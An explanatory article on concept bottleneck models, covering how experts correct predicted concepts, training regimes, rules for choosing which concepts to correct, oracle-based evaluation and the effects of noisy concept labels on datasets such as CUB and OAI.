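# Concept Bottleneck Models Under Expert Intervention: Assumptions and Failure Modes

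## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does an expert change in it?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that first predicts a set of concepts, which are human-readable attributes of the input such as "bone spurs present" or "wing is black", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person can read and change the predicted concepts. If a radiologist notices a bone spur that the model missed, she can mark it as present, and the model computes a new answer from the changed concepts.

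In 2009 researchers were already recognising faces and animals through lists of attributes, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks, gave it its present name, and studied what happens when someone corrects the concepts on a new input after training. Interest grew quickly, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works on such models, over 80% of them on images only. Medicine is the usual motivation, because doctors have to answer for their decisions and already reason in terms like "joint space narrowing". The design is also used outside image recognition. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point to systems in which the concepts are a fixed list of questions.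 A language model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action.

### The two parts

Write *x* for the input, *c* for its list of *k* true concept values, and *y* for the task label, the thing the model is ultimately supposed to predict. The concept encoder *g* maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = *g*(*x*). The label predictor *f* maps those to a prediction, so the whole model is

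$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

The label predictor receives the concepts and nothing else. That restriction is what gives a correction its force. Compare a network that predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same image: its concept predictions may be excellent, but overwriting one of them leaves the answer exactly where it was, because no path runs from concept to answer. (Some later designs deliberately add a bypass, a second route from the input to the label predictor, and pay for it with a less clean correction.)

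Building a CBM takes only small changes to an ordinary image network. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to *k* units, one per concept, and added a training term that pulls each unit towards its concept label. Almost all of the computation stays in the encoder. For knee X-rays, their encoder was an 18-layer image network and their label predictor was a small three-layer network. For bird photographs, the label predictor was a single linear layer, which is a table of weights.

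In the plain version, each concept is one number, usually a probability if the concept is yes-or-no. Other versions use several numbers per concept, such as the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector computed from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a definition that covers both. The encoder outputs *k* representations of *m* numbers each, and a scoring function turns each representation into the probability that its concept is present. In the plain version, *m* = 1.

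Each training example must include *x*, *c* and *y*. The concept labels take the most work to collect, since a task with ten concepts requires ten extra annotations per image. After training, the model requires no concept labels because it predicts the concepts itself.

CUB, one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature, comes from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, from beak shape to belly colour. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes as concepts, gave every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote, and used the species as the task label.

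OAI stands for the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of knee osteoarthritis that enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* overview. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from it, each of one knee at one visit. Radiologists graded ten concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the task label was a four-level severity grade.

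Among 123 papers published since 2020, Skirzyński and colleagues counted 72 that used CUB and six that used OAI, so most of what the field knows about corrections comes from bird images. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which many encoders are first trained, so an encoder may already have been trained on some of the test images.

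### Three ways to train it

Training has two aims, to get the task label right and to get the concepts right. A single loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, can combine them:

$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

Here *L*<sub>Y</sub> measures the error on the task label, *L*<sub>C</sub> measures the error on one concept, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, because training no longer pushes the units in the middle to match the concepts they are named after. Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best task accuracy among those that still predicted the concepts well. They used 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

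Joint training minimises this loss for both parts at once, so the encoder can slightly change how it predicts each concept if that improves the final answer.

Sequential training first trains the encoder on the concept labels alone and holds it fixed afterward. The label predictor then trains on the encoder's predictions, errors included, and adjusts to them. Sequential training behaves like joint training with a very large λ.

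In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, and the label predictor learns the task from the true concept labels. The label predictor receives the encoder's predictions only at test time.

These implementation details determine what a correction does. Suppose an encoder outputs about 0.6 when bone spurs are present and 0.1 when they are absent. A label predictor trained sequentially on those outputs learns to treat 0.6 as a definite yes. When an expert then enters a 1, the label predictor has to extrapolate, because values near 1 rarely appeared in its training data. An independently trained label predictor has the opposite problem, because it was trained on 0s and 1s and the encoder's raw 0.6 is the unfamiliar value.

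So independent training should do worse when nobody intervenes and better when somebody does, which is roughly what Koh and colleagues found. Without intervention, joint training misclassified 19.9% of the test birds and independent training misclassified 24.0%. On the knee data, independent training did slightly worse before intervention but better once all ten concepts were corrected. Knab and colleagues note that joint training is nevertheless among the most common choices. Convenience is one plausible reason, since independent training needs true concept labels for both parts, whereas a sequential label predictor can also learn from images that have only a task label.

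### Overwriting a concept

Let *S* be the set of concepts that the expert changes, and *v*<sub>j</sub> the value she enters for concept *j*. An intervention builds a mixed list

$$\tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } j \in S,\\ \hat{c}_j & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and runs the label predictor on it, which gives the new prediction *f*(c̃). Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it this way for the case where every entered value is the true one. That case deserves its own word. A correction is an intervention that sets a concept to its annotated value; it is partial if it covers some of the labelled concepts and full if it covers them all. Nothing in the mechanism requires the entered value to be true, and Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, state explicitly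 that it may just as well reflect what the user believes. Most published experiments study corrections. A clinic gets interventions.

Take a toy model for knee X-rays with two concepts. For one patient the encoder outputs 0.2 for bone spurs and 0.9 for joint narrowing. The label predictor computes the score

2 × spurs + narrowing − 1.5

and passes it through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. The score is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.2, and the probability of severe disease is about 0.45. At a cut-off of one half, the model predicts that the disease is not severe.

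The radiologist looks at the image, finds a clear spur and sets that concept to 1. The score becomes 2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.4, the probability rises to about 0.80, and the prediction flips. Had she started with the narrowing instead, very little would have happened:

| What the expert sets | Spurs | Narrowing | Score | Probability of severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
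| Narrowing | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Spurs | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

With a linear label predictor, an intervention changes the score by the concept's weight times the change in the concept's value. Spurs have twice the weight of the other concept, and the encoder was wrong about them by 0.8 rather than 0.1, so correcting them moves the score sixteen times as far.

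The expert's correction does not rerun the encoder, so the narrowing value remains 0.9 even if spurs and narrowing usually occur together. Knab and colleagues describe later models that do revise the remaining concepts after each correction. The correction also leaves the weights unchanged, so the encoder remains prone to missing faint spurs in later patients. Koh and colleagues left the question of how a model might learn from its corrections to future work.

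An intervention edits the concept's value inside the model and leaves the knee unchanged, so it can improve the prediction even when the concept does not cause the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling. Inducing it in a healthy knee would not produce arthritis, but if swelling accompanies severe arthritis, entering it into the model still helps the prediction.

A radiologist corrects the concepts rather than overwriting the answer because, in many tasks, concepts are easier to judge. Most people can report the colour of a bird's wing, for example, even though few can tell 200 species apart. Laguna and colleagues add that the relation between concepts and answer may be nonlinear and unknown to the user, so a doctor can be sure of a finding without knowing how far it should move the estimate. The label predictor makes that adjustment. The bottleneck offers little to an expert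 who is already confident of the final answer.

Overwriting a concept can be harder than typing a 1, because many classifiers pass the label predictor a logit, the raw score before the sigmoid, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of the values the encoder had produced in training for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". They suspected that this ad hoc choice was part of the reason corrections on the birds worked less well for sequential and joint training. When they retrained a joint model to pass on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

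In a CEM, the expert still enters "present" or "absent", and the model then swaps one vector for another. Both vectors depend on the image, so the new one can carry more information than the expert's yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the general point that an intervention acts through the concept's representation, so the edit includes anything else that representation encodes.

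### The intervention curve and the three measures

Researchers usually test whether corrections help by simulating the expert. The test data already contain the concept labels, so a program can replace the model's predicted concepts with the true values, first for one concept, then for two, and so on, and record the task accuracy each time. Plotting accuracy against the number of corrected concepts gives the intervention curve.

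The left end of the curve shows how the model performs without corrections. At the right end, every concept has been corrected, so a plain CBM no longer uses the encoder's concept predictions, and any remaining error comes from the label predictor or from information that the concepts do not contain. Between the two ends, the curve depends heavily on the order of the corrections. In the toy example, the probability goes from 0.45 to 0.80 to 0.82 if spurs are corrected first, and from 0.45 to 0.48 to 0.82 if narrowing is corrected first. On OAI, Koh and colleagues used one fixed order for all patients, starting with the concept whose correction alone had helped most on separate validation data. On CUB, they chose the order at random. Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing which concepts to correct first, including one that starts with the encoder's least certain predictions.

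The unit on the horizontal axis also varies. On CUB, researchers commonly correct whole groups of concepts, because a person looking at a wing reports its colour once rather than answering separately for red, black and brown. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows this practice. Ten steps on such a curve may represent several dozen individual concepts, so it cannot be compared directly with a curve that counts concepts one by one. For OAI, the vertical axis often shows error instead of accuracy, because Koh and colleagues treated the severity grade as a number to estimate. A helpful correction then lowers the curve.

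Espinosa Zarlenga lists the three properties that researchers usually report. Task accuracy is how often *f*(*g*(*x*)) matches the task label. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts match their labels, averaged over the concepts. High concept accuracy can hide several errors on a single bird. The encoders that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB got only about 3.4% of concepts wrong, but with 112 concepts, that averages nearly four wrong concepts per bird.

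The third property, intervenability, is the degree to which task accuracy rises as more concepts are corrected. Laguna and colleagues turned it into a formula, the average drop in task loss that an intervention brings:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L_Y(f(\hat{c}),\,y) - L_Y(f(c'),\,y)\,\big],$$

where *c*′ is the list of concept values after the intervention and the average runs over inputs and over the ways of choosing what to change. A positive number means that interventions help. If the patient in the example does have severe disease, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, entering the spur lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.22, a gain of 0.58. If the disease is not severe after all, the same truthful correction raises the loss by 1.02. Single cases like that are unavoidable whenever concepts predict the label only on average. Intervention harm means something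 worse, namely that the expected task error goes up after concepts have been set to their true values.

Neither concept accuracy nor label accuracy is a substitute for measuring intervenability. On OAI, Koh and colleagues changed only the label predictor, from a small network to a linear one. Corrections became less effective, although the two models had similar concept and label accuracy beforehand, and they could not explain why. A rise in label accuracy as more concepts are corrected also doesn't establish that a model's representations carry little beyond their concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* treats a steady rise as a sign of this, but Espinosa Zarlenga reports rising curves for CEMs, which are built to carry more.

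A CBM's accuracy can rise a lot with interventions and still end below that of an ordinary network, which has no concepts and needs no expert. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore subtract the ordinary network's accuracy from the CBM's accuracy after interventions. This difference is more useful than the rise alone for anyone deciding whether to pay for concept labels and expert time.

### What must hold for a correction to help

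When the radiologist changed 0.2 to 1, the answer moved in the right direction because the example quietly granted her five things:

1. The concept labels are right, and the encoder has learned what they name. A unit labelled "bone spurs" that in fact responds to the make of the X-ray machine gives her nothing meaningful to correct.
2. The concepts cover the task. Once they are known, the image should contain nothing further about the label, which Espinosa Zarlenga writes as *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0: given the concepts, input and label share almost no information.
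3. The representations carry nothing else. If the 0.2 also encoded something useful about the rest of the knee, typing a 1 would erase it.
4. Test inputs resemble the training inputs. A partial correction leaves the other concepts as the encoder predicted them, and on an unfamiliar kind of image those predictions may be poor.
5. The expert is right, and the model responds sensibly to what she enters. The toy model returns 0.80 whether or not the spur exists, and with a negative weight on spurs it would have treated a real one as good news.

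## How much do corrections help in the standard test?

In the standard test, a program stands in for the expert and copies the true concept values from the dataset. Koh and colleagues introduced this test and called the program an oracle because it can return the true value of any concept. The procedure has changed little since. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, for example, overwrites randomly chosen concept groups with their annotated values, repeats this five times and averages the results.

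### The first results

The oracle's corrections greatly reduced the error on the knee X-rays, where the severity grade runs from 0 to 3. Before any correction, the three kinds of CBM had a root mean square error (RMSE) between 0.418 and 0.435, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network without concepts. RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses count for more. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error to about 0.3. The fixed order put the most helpful concepts first, so this result shows the effect of two well-chosen corrections.

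Corrections also raised accuracy substantially on CUB, but this required correcting several concept groups. When the groups were corrected in random order, many of the oracle's answers were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

Two of the knee models behaved differently. One was trained jointly with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, which put very little weight on the concepts. Its error rose slightly when it received the true concept values, because its label predictor had learned to use what the encoder's units represented, which differed from the true concepts. The other model, which had a linear label predictor, gained less than its similarly accurate counterpart.

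Accuracy before intervention does not predict how much intervention helps, because it measures the label predictor only on values the encoder produces. Two label predictors can give the same answers for all of those values but disagree when the expert sets a concept to 1.

This can't be the full explanation, because the linear model also gained less under independent training, where the label predictor learns from true concept values. Koh and colleagues concluded that the flexibility of the label predictor itself matters. They added that average concept accuracy may hide large differences between individual concepts.

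*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which follows the same protocol, reports that plain CBMs may also get worse when the oracle corrects several concepts, so rising error is not limited to one badly weighted model. The paper attributes the problem to extra information in the concept representations.

### Which concept to correct first

An expert with time for only two or three corrections needs to know which concepts to correct first. Shin and colleagues compared six rules that score each concept and rank the concepts by score. The toy knee model illustrates how the rules differ. It predicts 0.2 for a spur that is present and 0.9 for narrowing, and it gives spurs double weight.

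Random choice, the baseline, gives both concepts the same chance. Half the time the radiologist starts with the narrowing, which barely moves the prediction.

Selection by uncertainty starts with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to one half. The score is 1/|ĉ − 0.5|, which is 3.3 for spurs and 2.5 for narrowing, so spurs come first. The rule takes little compute, but it doesn't account for whether a concept matters for the answer, and it ranks a confident mistake last.

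Selection by influence scores each concept by multiplying its predicted value by the slope of the label predictor's output for that concept. With several possible labels, it adds up the absolute values. In a linear model the slope is the weight, so spurs score 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and narrowing scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The radiologist therefore checks the narrowing first and wastes her time. A concept that the encoder wrongly puts near zero gets a score near zero, however large its weight, so the rule tends to pass over the findings that the encoder missed.

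Selection by expected change tries out both possible answers before anyone gives one. It runs the label predictor with the concept at 0 and again at 1, measures how far each result lies from the current prediction, and weights the two distances by the encoder's own probabilities:

$$s_j = (1-\hat{c}_j)\,D\big(\hat{y}_{c_j=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_j\,D\big(\hat{y}_{c_j=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big).$$

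*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For spurs, the probability of severe disease would fall to 0.35 or rise to 0.80, and the score is 0.067. For narrowing, the probability would be 0.25 or 0.48, and the score is only 0.010 because the encoder assigns a low probability to the large drop. A similar rule measures how much less uncertain the answer would become.

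The sixth rule picks the concept with the largest actual error, which here is spurs, at 0.8 against 0.1 for narrowing. Only someone who has the true values can apply this rule, so it serves as a benchmark for the other rules.

None of these scores takes account of the fact that some concepts cost more to check than others. A doctor can read one finding off the image and needs a second scan for another. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore divide by the cost:

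$$s_j = \frac{\hat{c}_j\,(1-\hat{c}_j)\,\big|f(\hat{c};\,c_j=1) - f(\hat{c};\,c_j=0)\big|}{\text{cost}_j}.$$

The factor ĉ(1 − ĉ) is largest when the encoder is most uncertain, and the difference measures how much the answer depends on the concept. The procedure checks the concept with the highest score, updates the prediction and rescores the rest. It stops when the prediction leaves the range in which the model hands the case to a person, when no remaining concept would change the answer, or when the budget runs out.

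| Rule | Score for spurs | Score for narrowing | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 3.3 | 2.5 | Spurs |
| Influence on the label | 0.4 | 0.9 | Narrowing |
| Expected change in the prediction | 0.067 | 0.010 | Spurs |
| Expected drop in the answer's uncertainty | 0.069 | 0.009 | Spurs |
| Expected change per unit of cost, equal costs | 0.072 | 0.020 | Spurs |

Under the rule that accounts for checking time, the radiologist should check the narrowing first only if the spurs would take more than about three and a half times as long to check.

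### What a good choice is worth

On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections per bird to halve the task error when they chose the corrections at random, but only 12 when they chose them by uncertainty. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points with random choice and by more than 16 with choice by uncertainty.

Choosing concepts at random does so badly because the encoder already gets most of them right. If it gets about four of 112 wrong, 20 random corrections fix fewer than one of those errors on average, and the rest confirm what the encoder predicted. The missed errors matter, because Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept raised the task error by 25%.

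Their main result is that an informed choice of corrections can make the error more than ten times smaller than a random choice of the same number. This ratio exaggerates the better rule's advantage on CUB, where correcting everything brought the error to zero. Near the end of such a curve, the ratio can be large even when one rule has only a few errors left, because the other has almost none. The saving in the expert's effort is smaller, 12 corrections instead of 43.

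The advantage over random choice shrinks again when the expert corrects concepts by group. CUB's 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as all the possible wing colours. Halving the error took 11 groups when they were chosen at random and 7 when they were chosen by uncertainty. Shin and colleagues scored each group by averaging over its members, which probably blurs the differences between groups, and selection by influence no longer beat random choice. A second value from the same group also gives the model less information than a value from elsewhere on the bird. Seven groups contain about 28 concepts on average, so the expert enters more values than the 12 she would have entered one by one, but she answers only seven questions, which may well be less work.

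Computing time hardly matters compared with the expert's time. Shin and colleagues estimated from the records of CUB's annotators that a person takes about 0.7 seconds per concept. The encoder took about 19 milliseconds per image and the label predictor 0.03 milliseconds. Selection by expected change runs the label predictor 226 times for 112 concepts, which takes about 7 milliseconds in total. They also found that this rule tended to start with concepts that had taken the annotators longer.

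Sharing one pool of corrections across a batch of images also saves effort. When Shin and colleagues did this, hard images could receive more corrections than easy ones, and the error fell faster than with an equal allowance for each image.

No rule was best in every setting. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin photographs with 22 usable concepts and a benign-or-malignant label, expected change did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller than on CUB, and about 29% error remained after full correction. Under sequential and joint training, corrections on SkinCon raised the error whichever rule was used. The rule based on the largest drop in the answer's uncertainty did worse than random choice on CUB when training was sequential or joint. On synthetic data, the same rule did worse than random choice when every class had its own distinctive concepts, but better than all the other practical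 rules when classes came in clusters of ten similar ones. Choosing concepts by the encoder's uncertainty did relatively poorly when the inputs were extremely noisy, presumably because the encoder's confidence then had little to do with its mistakes.

More recently, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) ranked combinations of concepts in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train a small set of decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each path through a tree tests up to three concepts together, and the expert checks the paths whose contribution varies most between the possible labels. They tested this on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between training and testing. With seven corrected combinations, the tree model matched the accuracy that a linear model reached with 30 corrected combinations. Each combination can contain three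 concepts, so seven steps can mean correcting up to 21 values. The tree model starts from a lower accuracy, 47.9% against 51.8%, but overtakes the linear model after one step.

Shen and colleagues also worked with news articles and restaurant reviews, and labelled the concepts of some misclassified texts by hand. On these texts, ranking concepts by weight times predicted value did worse than choosing them at random. This ranking is nearly the influence rule from the toy example, so it may have done badly because it ranks missed concepts too low. In one review, which praised the food and asked only for quieter music, the linear model predicted five stars instead of four because it had wrongly detected the concept "customer expectations". The tree ranking put that concept in its first combination, and one step fixed the prediction.

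### Letting one correction change the other concepts

Correcting one concept in a plain CBM does not change its predictions for the others, so an expert who enters "mainly yellow" for a warbler may also have to correct "yellow belly".

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the encoder predict how the concepts vary together. It outputs a mean for each concept's logit and a covariance matrix for all of them. When the expert corrects one concept, the mean of every other logit moves by

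$$\frac{\text{covariance of the two logits}}{\text{variance of the corrected logit}} \times \text{shift of the corrected logit}.$$

Suppose the encoder gives "mainly yellow" a probability of 0.2 and "yellow belly" 0.4, both logits have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The expert confirms "mainly yellow", and the model raises that logit by 2.58, the most that a 99% confidence region allows here. Without another answer from the expert, the logit for "yellow belly" also rises by 0.8 × 2.58 ≈ 2.06, from −0.41 to 1.65, and its probability goes from 0.40 to about 0.84.

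Many CBMs enter a fixed percentile value when an expert intervenes on a concept. If the encoder was already more confident than that value, an expert's confirmation would lower the logit and shift related concepts in the wrong direction. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore treats choosing the concept and choosing the value to enter as separate decisions, and tests them in combination.

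Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that their model was about as accurate as its rivals before correction, scoring 69.9% on CUB against 67.7% for a CBM with yes-or-no concepts. It improved much faster than its rivals with corrections, especially the first few. An older design that predicts the concepts one after another also captures their relations, but took 14 times as long to run.

An existing model can get a similar ability without retraining. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network between the encoder and the label predictor. The network uses the expert's corrections and the model's other predictions to improve the estimates for uncorrected concepts, leaving the corrections fixed. The uncertainty rule then uses the revised values to pick the next concept, so the expert isn't asked about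 concepts that earlier answers have settled. Much of the gain came from combining the revised values with this rule, and less from the revised values alone.

On CUB, the plain model needed corrections to about 24 of the 28 groups to reach its final accuracy of 93.9%, while the realigned model needed about 16. On AwA2, a collection of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 attributes, realignment reduced the number of corrections needed for 98% accuracy from 19 to 12. Both are savings of roughly a third. The paper also reports a saving of over 70%, but that figure refers to concept error. Reducing concept error tenfold on AwA2 took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits for which Singhi and colleagues used only eight concepts, realignment could help little because accuracy stayed below 38% even when every concept was corrected.

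Spreading a correction to other concepts can also lower accuracy, because the model may have learned the wrong relations between them. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, filled in each uncorrected concept with the average of the most similar corrected ones. When they measured similarity by how often concepts occur together in the training labels, accuracy on CUB improved, mostly when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. When they measured it from the representations inside a CEM, accuracy fell by up to 10%.

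In the newest comparison, stochastic CBMs showed a milder form of the same problem. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaces the covariance matrix with a set of typical concept profiles, such as "black all over", and the encoder estimates how well each profile fits the image. A correction updates the profiles' weights by Bayes' rule, which is exact and doesn't require anyone to choose how far to move a logit. For example, if a "yellow all over" profile has weight 0.3 and gives "mainly yellow" and "yellow belly" a probability of 0.9 each, while the other profiles have a combined weight of 0.7 and give each concept 0.1, the probability of a yellow belly is 0.34. Once the expert confirms "mainly yellow", the first profile's weight rises to 0.79 and the probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.74.

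After five corrections on CUB, this model reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for a stochastic CBM and 76.8% for a CBM with independent yes-or-no concepts. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday photographs, the stochastic CBM's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections before it recovered. Park attributes the drop to the push, because the uncertainty rule starts with the least certain concepts, for which the shift is large, and related concepts can move in the wrong direction.

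CUB favors these methods because, after the majority vote, its 200 species have at most 200 different lists of concept values. A few confirmed values rule out most of the lists, and a model that has learned which values occur together can predict the remaining values. The methods would probably help less on photographs where birds of the same species had different concept values. On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts, Park's model averaged 51.0% accuracy over the whole intervention curve and the stochastic CBM averaged 48.5%, a much smaller lead than the one after five corrections on CUB.

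### Reusing corrections on later images

Each of these corrections affects only the image it was made on. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to the model. The memory stores each correction together with the corrected image's encoding, which is the list of numbers that enters the encoder's last layer. For each new image, the program finds the nearest stored encoding. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the old correction, and otherwise the model predicts as usual. Steinmann and colleagues set the threshold as high as they could without reducing accuracy.

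They filled the memory with simulated corrections for CUB's test images, then tested the model on copies of those images altered with blur, noise, blacked-out patches or changed colours. Overall accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the images for which the program found a match, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. These results imply that only about one image in twenty had a match. Because the model was tested on copies of the corrected images, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a correction would help with a different bird of the same species.

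Training the model further on the corrected images did better on this test, with 74.7%. The memory did better on a set of handwritten digits with one digit almost missing from the training data, with 94.0% against 91.8% for further training. Steinmann and colleagues also point out that someone can find a wrong correction in the memory and delete it, which is hard to do with a retrained network.

The memory can also store known mistakes and flag new images that resemble them, before the expert has corrected anything. On ordinary CUB images, this worked barely better than the usual method, which flags predictions of low probability. It was clearly better when every species in the training images had a coloured patch in the corner that was absent at test time. Such a patch can make a model confidently wrong, and the usual method misses confident mistakes. For the flagged CUB images, correcting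 10 of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing.

### What the test takes for granted

The test assumes that the oracle judges every concept correctly, without uncertainty or fatigue. Koh and colleagues called their CUB results optimistic for this reason, and Steinmann and colleagues state the same assumption. It matters more for their method, because a mistaken correction stored in the memory would be applied to every similar image. Errors can also spread in methods that pass a correction on to related concepts, since a wrong answer about a bird's main colour also changes the prediction for its belly colour.

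The test also treats the annotations as the truth. The same annotations are used to train the encoder and to supply the expert's answers, so if the annotators consistently misjudged a concept, the corrections repeat their mistake and the score goes up. On CUB, majority voting gives every image of a species the same concept values, so a full set of corrections comes close to giving the model the species label. Shin and colleagues found that without majority voting, corrections chosen at random or by uncertainty didn't reduce the error at all.

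Something similar happens in the knee data. Radiologists use the concepts directly when they assign the severity grade, so the oracle's corrections contain part of the reasoning behind the label. The study's readers also skipped most of the concepts for participants whose knees never reached grade 2 on the original five-level scale, and the prepared dataset records those concepts as zero. For these participants, a "true" zero can mean that nobody assessed the concept, and it also indicates that the grade was low.

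The test images come from the same collection as the training images. The intervention curve counts every correction as one step, whether it fixes an error or confirms a value that was already right. A real expert doesn't know in advance which of the 112 values are wrong, so they have to spend time checking the right ones too.

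## Do concept labels guarantee that the model learns the concepts?

Concept labels don't guarantee that the model learns the concepts. A label can be wrong for its image, and an encoder can reproduce the labels without detecting the concepts they name. In either case, the model's value for a concept may not represent what the expert means by it.

### Labels that don't fit the image

Crowdworkers' answers for single photographs in CUB were noisy, so researchers usually replace them with the majority vote for each species. If most photographs of a sparrow species show a striped breast, even one taken from behind gets the label "striped breast". An expert looking at that photograph would instead describe the individual bird.

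The two descriptions can conflict even when the whole bird is visible. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that after majority voting the encoder predicts black underparts for the white birds too, and that this false value leads the label predictor to the right species. An expert who truthfully enters "white" can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one. For these birds, changing the value reduces the error only if the expert enters "black", which is false. Shin and colleagues consider this a fairness problem, because the model classifies the minority correctly only when it gets the concept wrong. They give an example they admit is exaggerated, in which most physicians in a dataset are white and race is one of the concepts, so the model recognises an Asian physician as a physician only if it gets the race wrong.

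Hidden body parts cause a different mismatch. A yes-or-no concept has no value for "not visible", and a common practice is to enter 0. Shin and colleagues tested this on CUB images for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. When they entered 0 for hidden parts, the task error kept rising, to more than seven times its starting level. A black tern with a hidden wing still belongs to a species with black wings, but a 0 for "black wing" counts as evidence against that species. An expert who can't see a part should therefore leave the model's prediction unchanged.

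The OAI knee data are better in one respect. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that each X-ray has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different labels. However, some of the zeros in OAI stand for findings that nobody assessed.

Skirzyński and colleagues checked the ten datasets that CBM papers use most. In the table below, noisy labels contain annotators' mistakes or doubts, missing labels are values nobody recorded (such as "not visible" in CUB), and subjective concepts depend on the annotator's judgement.

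| Dataset | Subject | Papers using it | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 | Animals | 22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CelebA | Faces | 21 | Yes | No | Yes |
| SkinCon | Skin conditions | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Derm7pt | Skin lesions | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OAI | Knee X-rays | 6 | Unknown | Yes | No |
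| PH2 | Skin lesions | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DTD | Textures | 4 | No | No | Yes |

Every dataset in the audit has at least one of the three problems, and CUB has all of them. The audit doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, and for subjective concepts there may be no such number. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses "time pressure" in emails as an example of a concept that involves judgement. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an email expresses time pressure, and they would then "correct" its label differently.

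### How much wrong labels cost

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from label noise. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability γ, trained a CBM on the noisy labels, and then corrected its concepts at test time.

| Flipped labels on CUB | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy after full correction |
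|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The damage accelerates because label noise shrinks the difference that the encoder has to learn from. At noise rate γ, the label "present" applies to a share 1 − γ of the birds that have a concept and a share γ of those that lack it. The difference between these shares is 1 − 2γ, which is 0.6 at 20% noise and only 0.2 at 40%.

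The 53.1% after full correction does not depend on the encoder, so noise must also damage the label predictor. For Le Conte's sparrow, a grey back was among the most important concepts in the clean model. At 40% noise, the weight of that concept was almost zero, so an expert who confirmed the grey back would hardly have changed the prediction.

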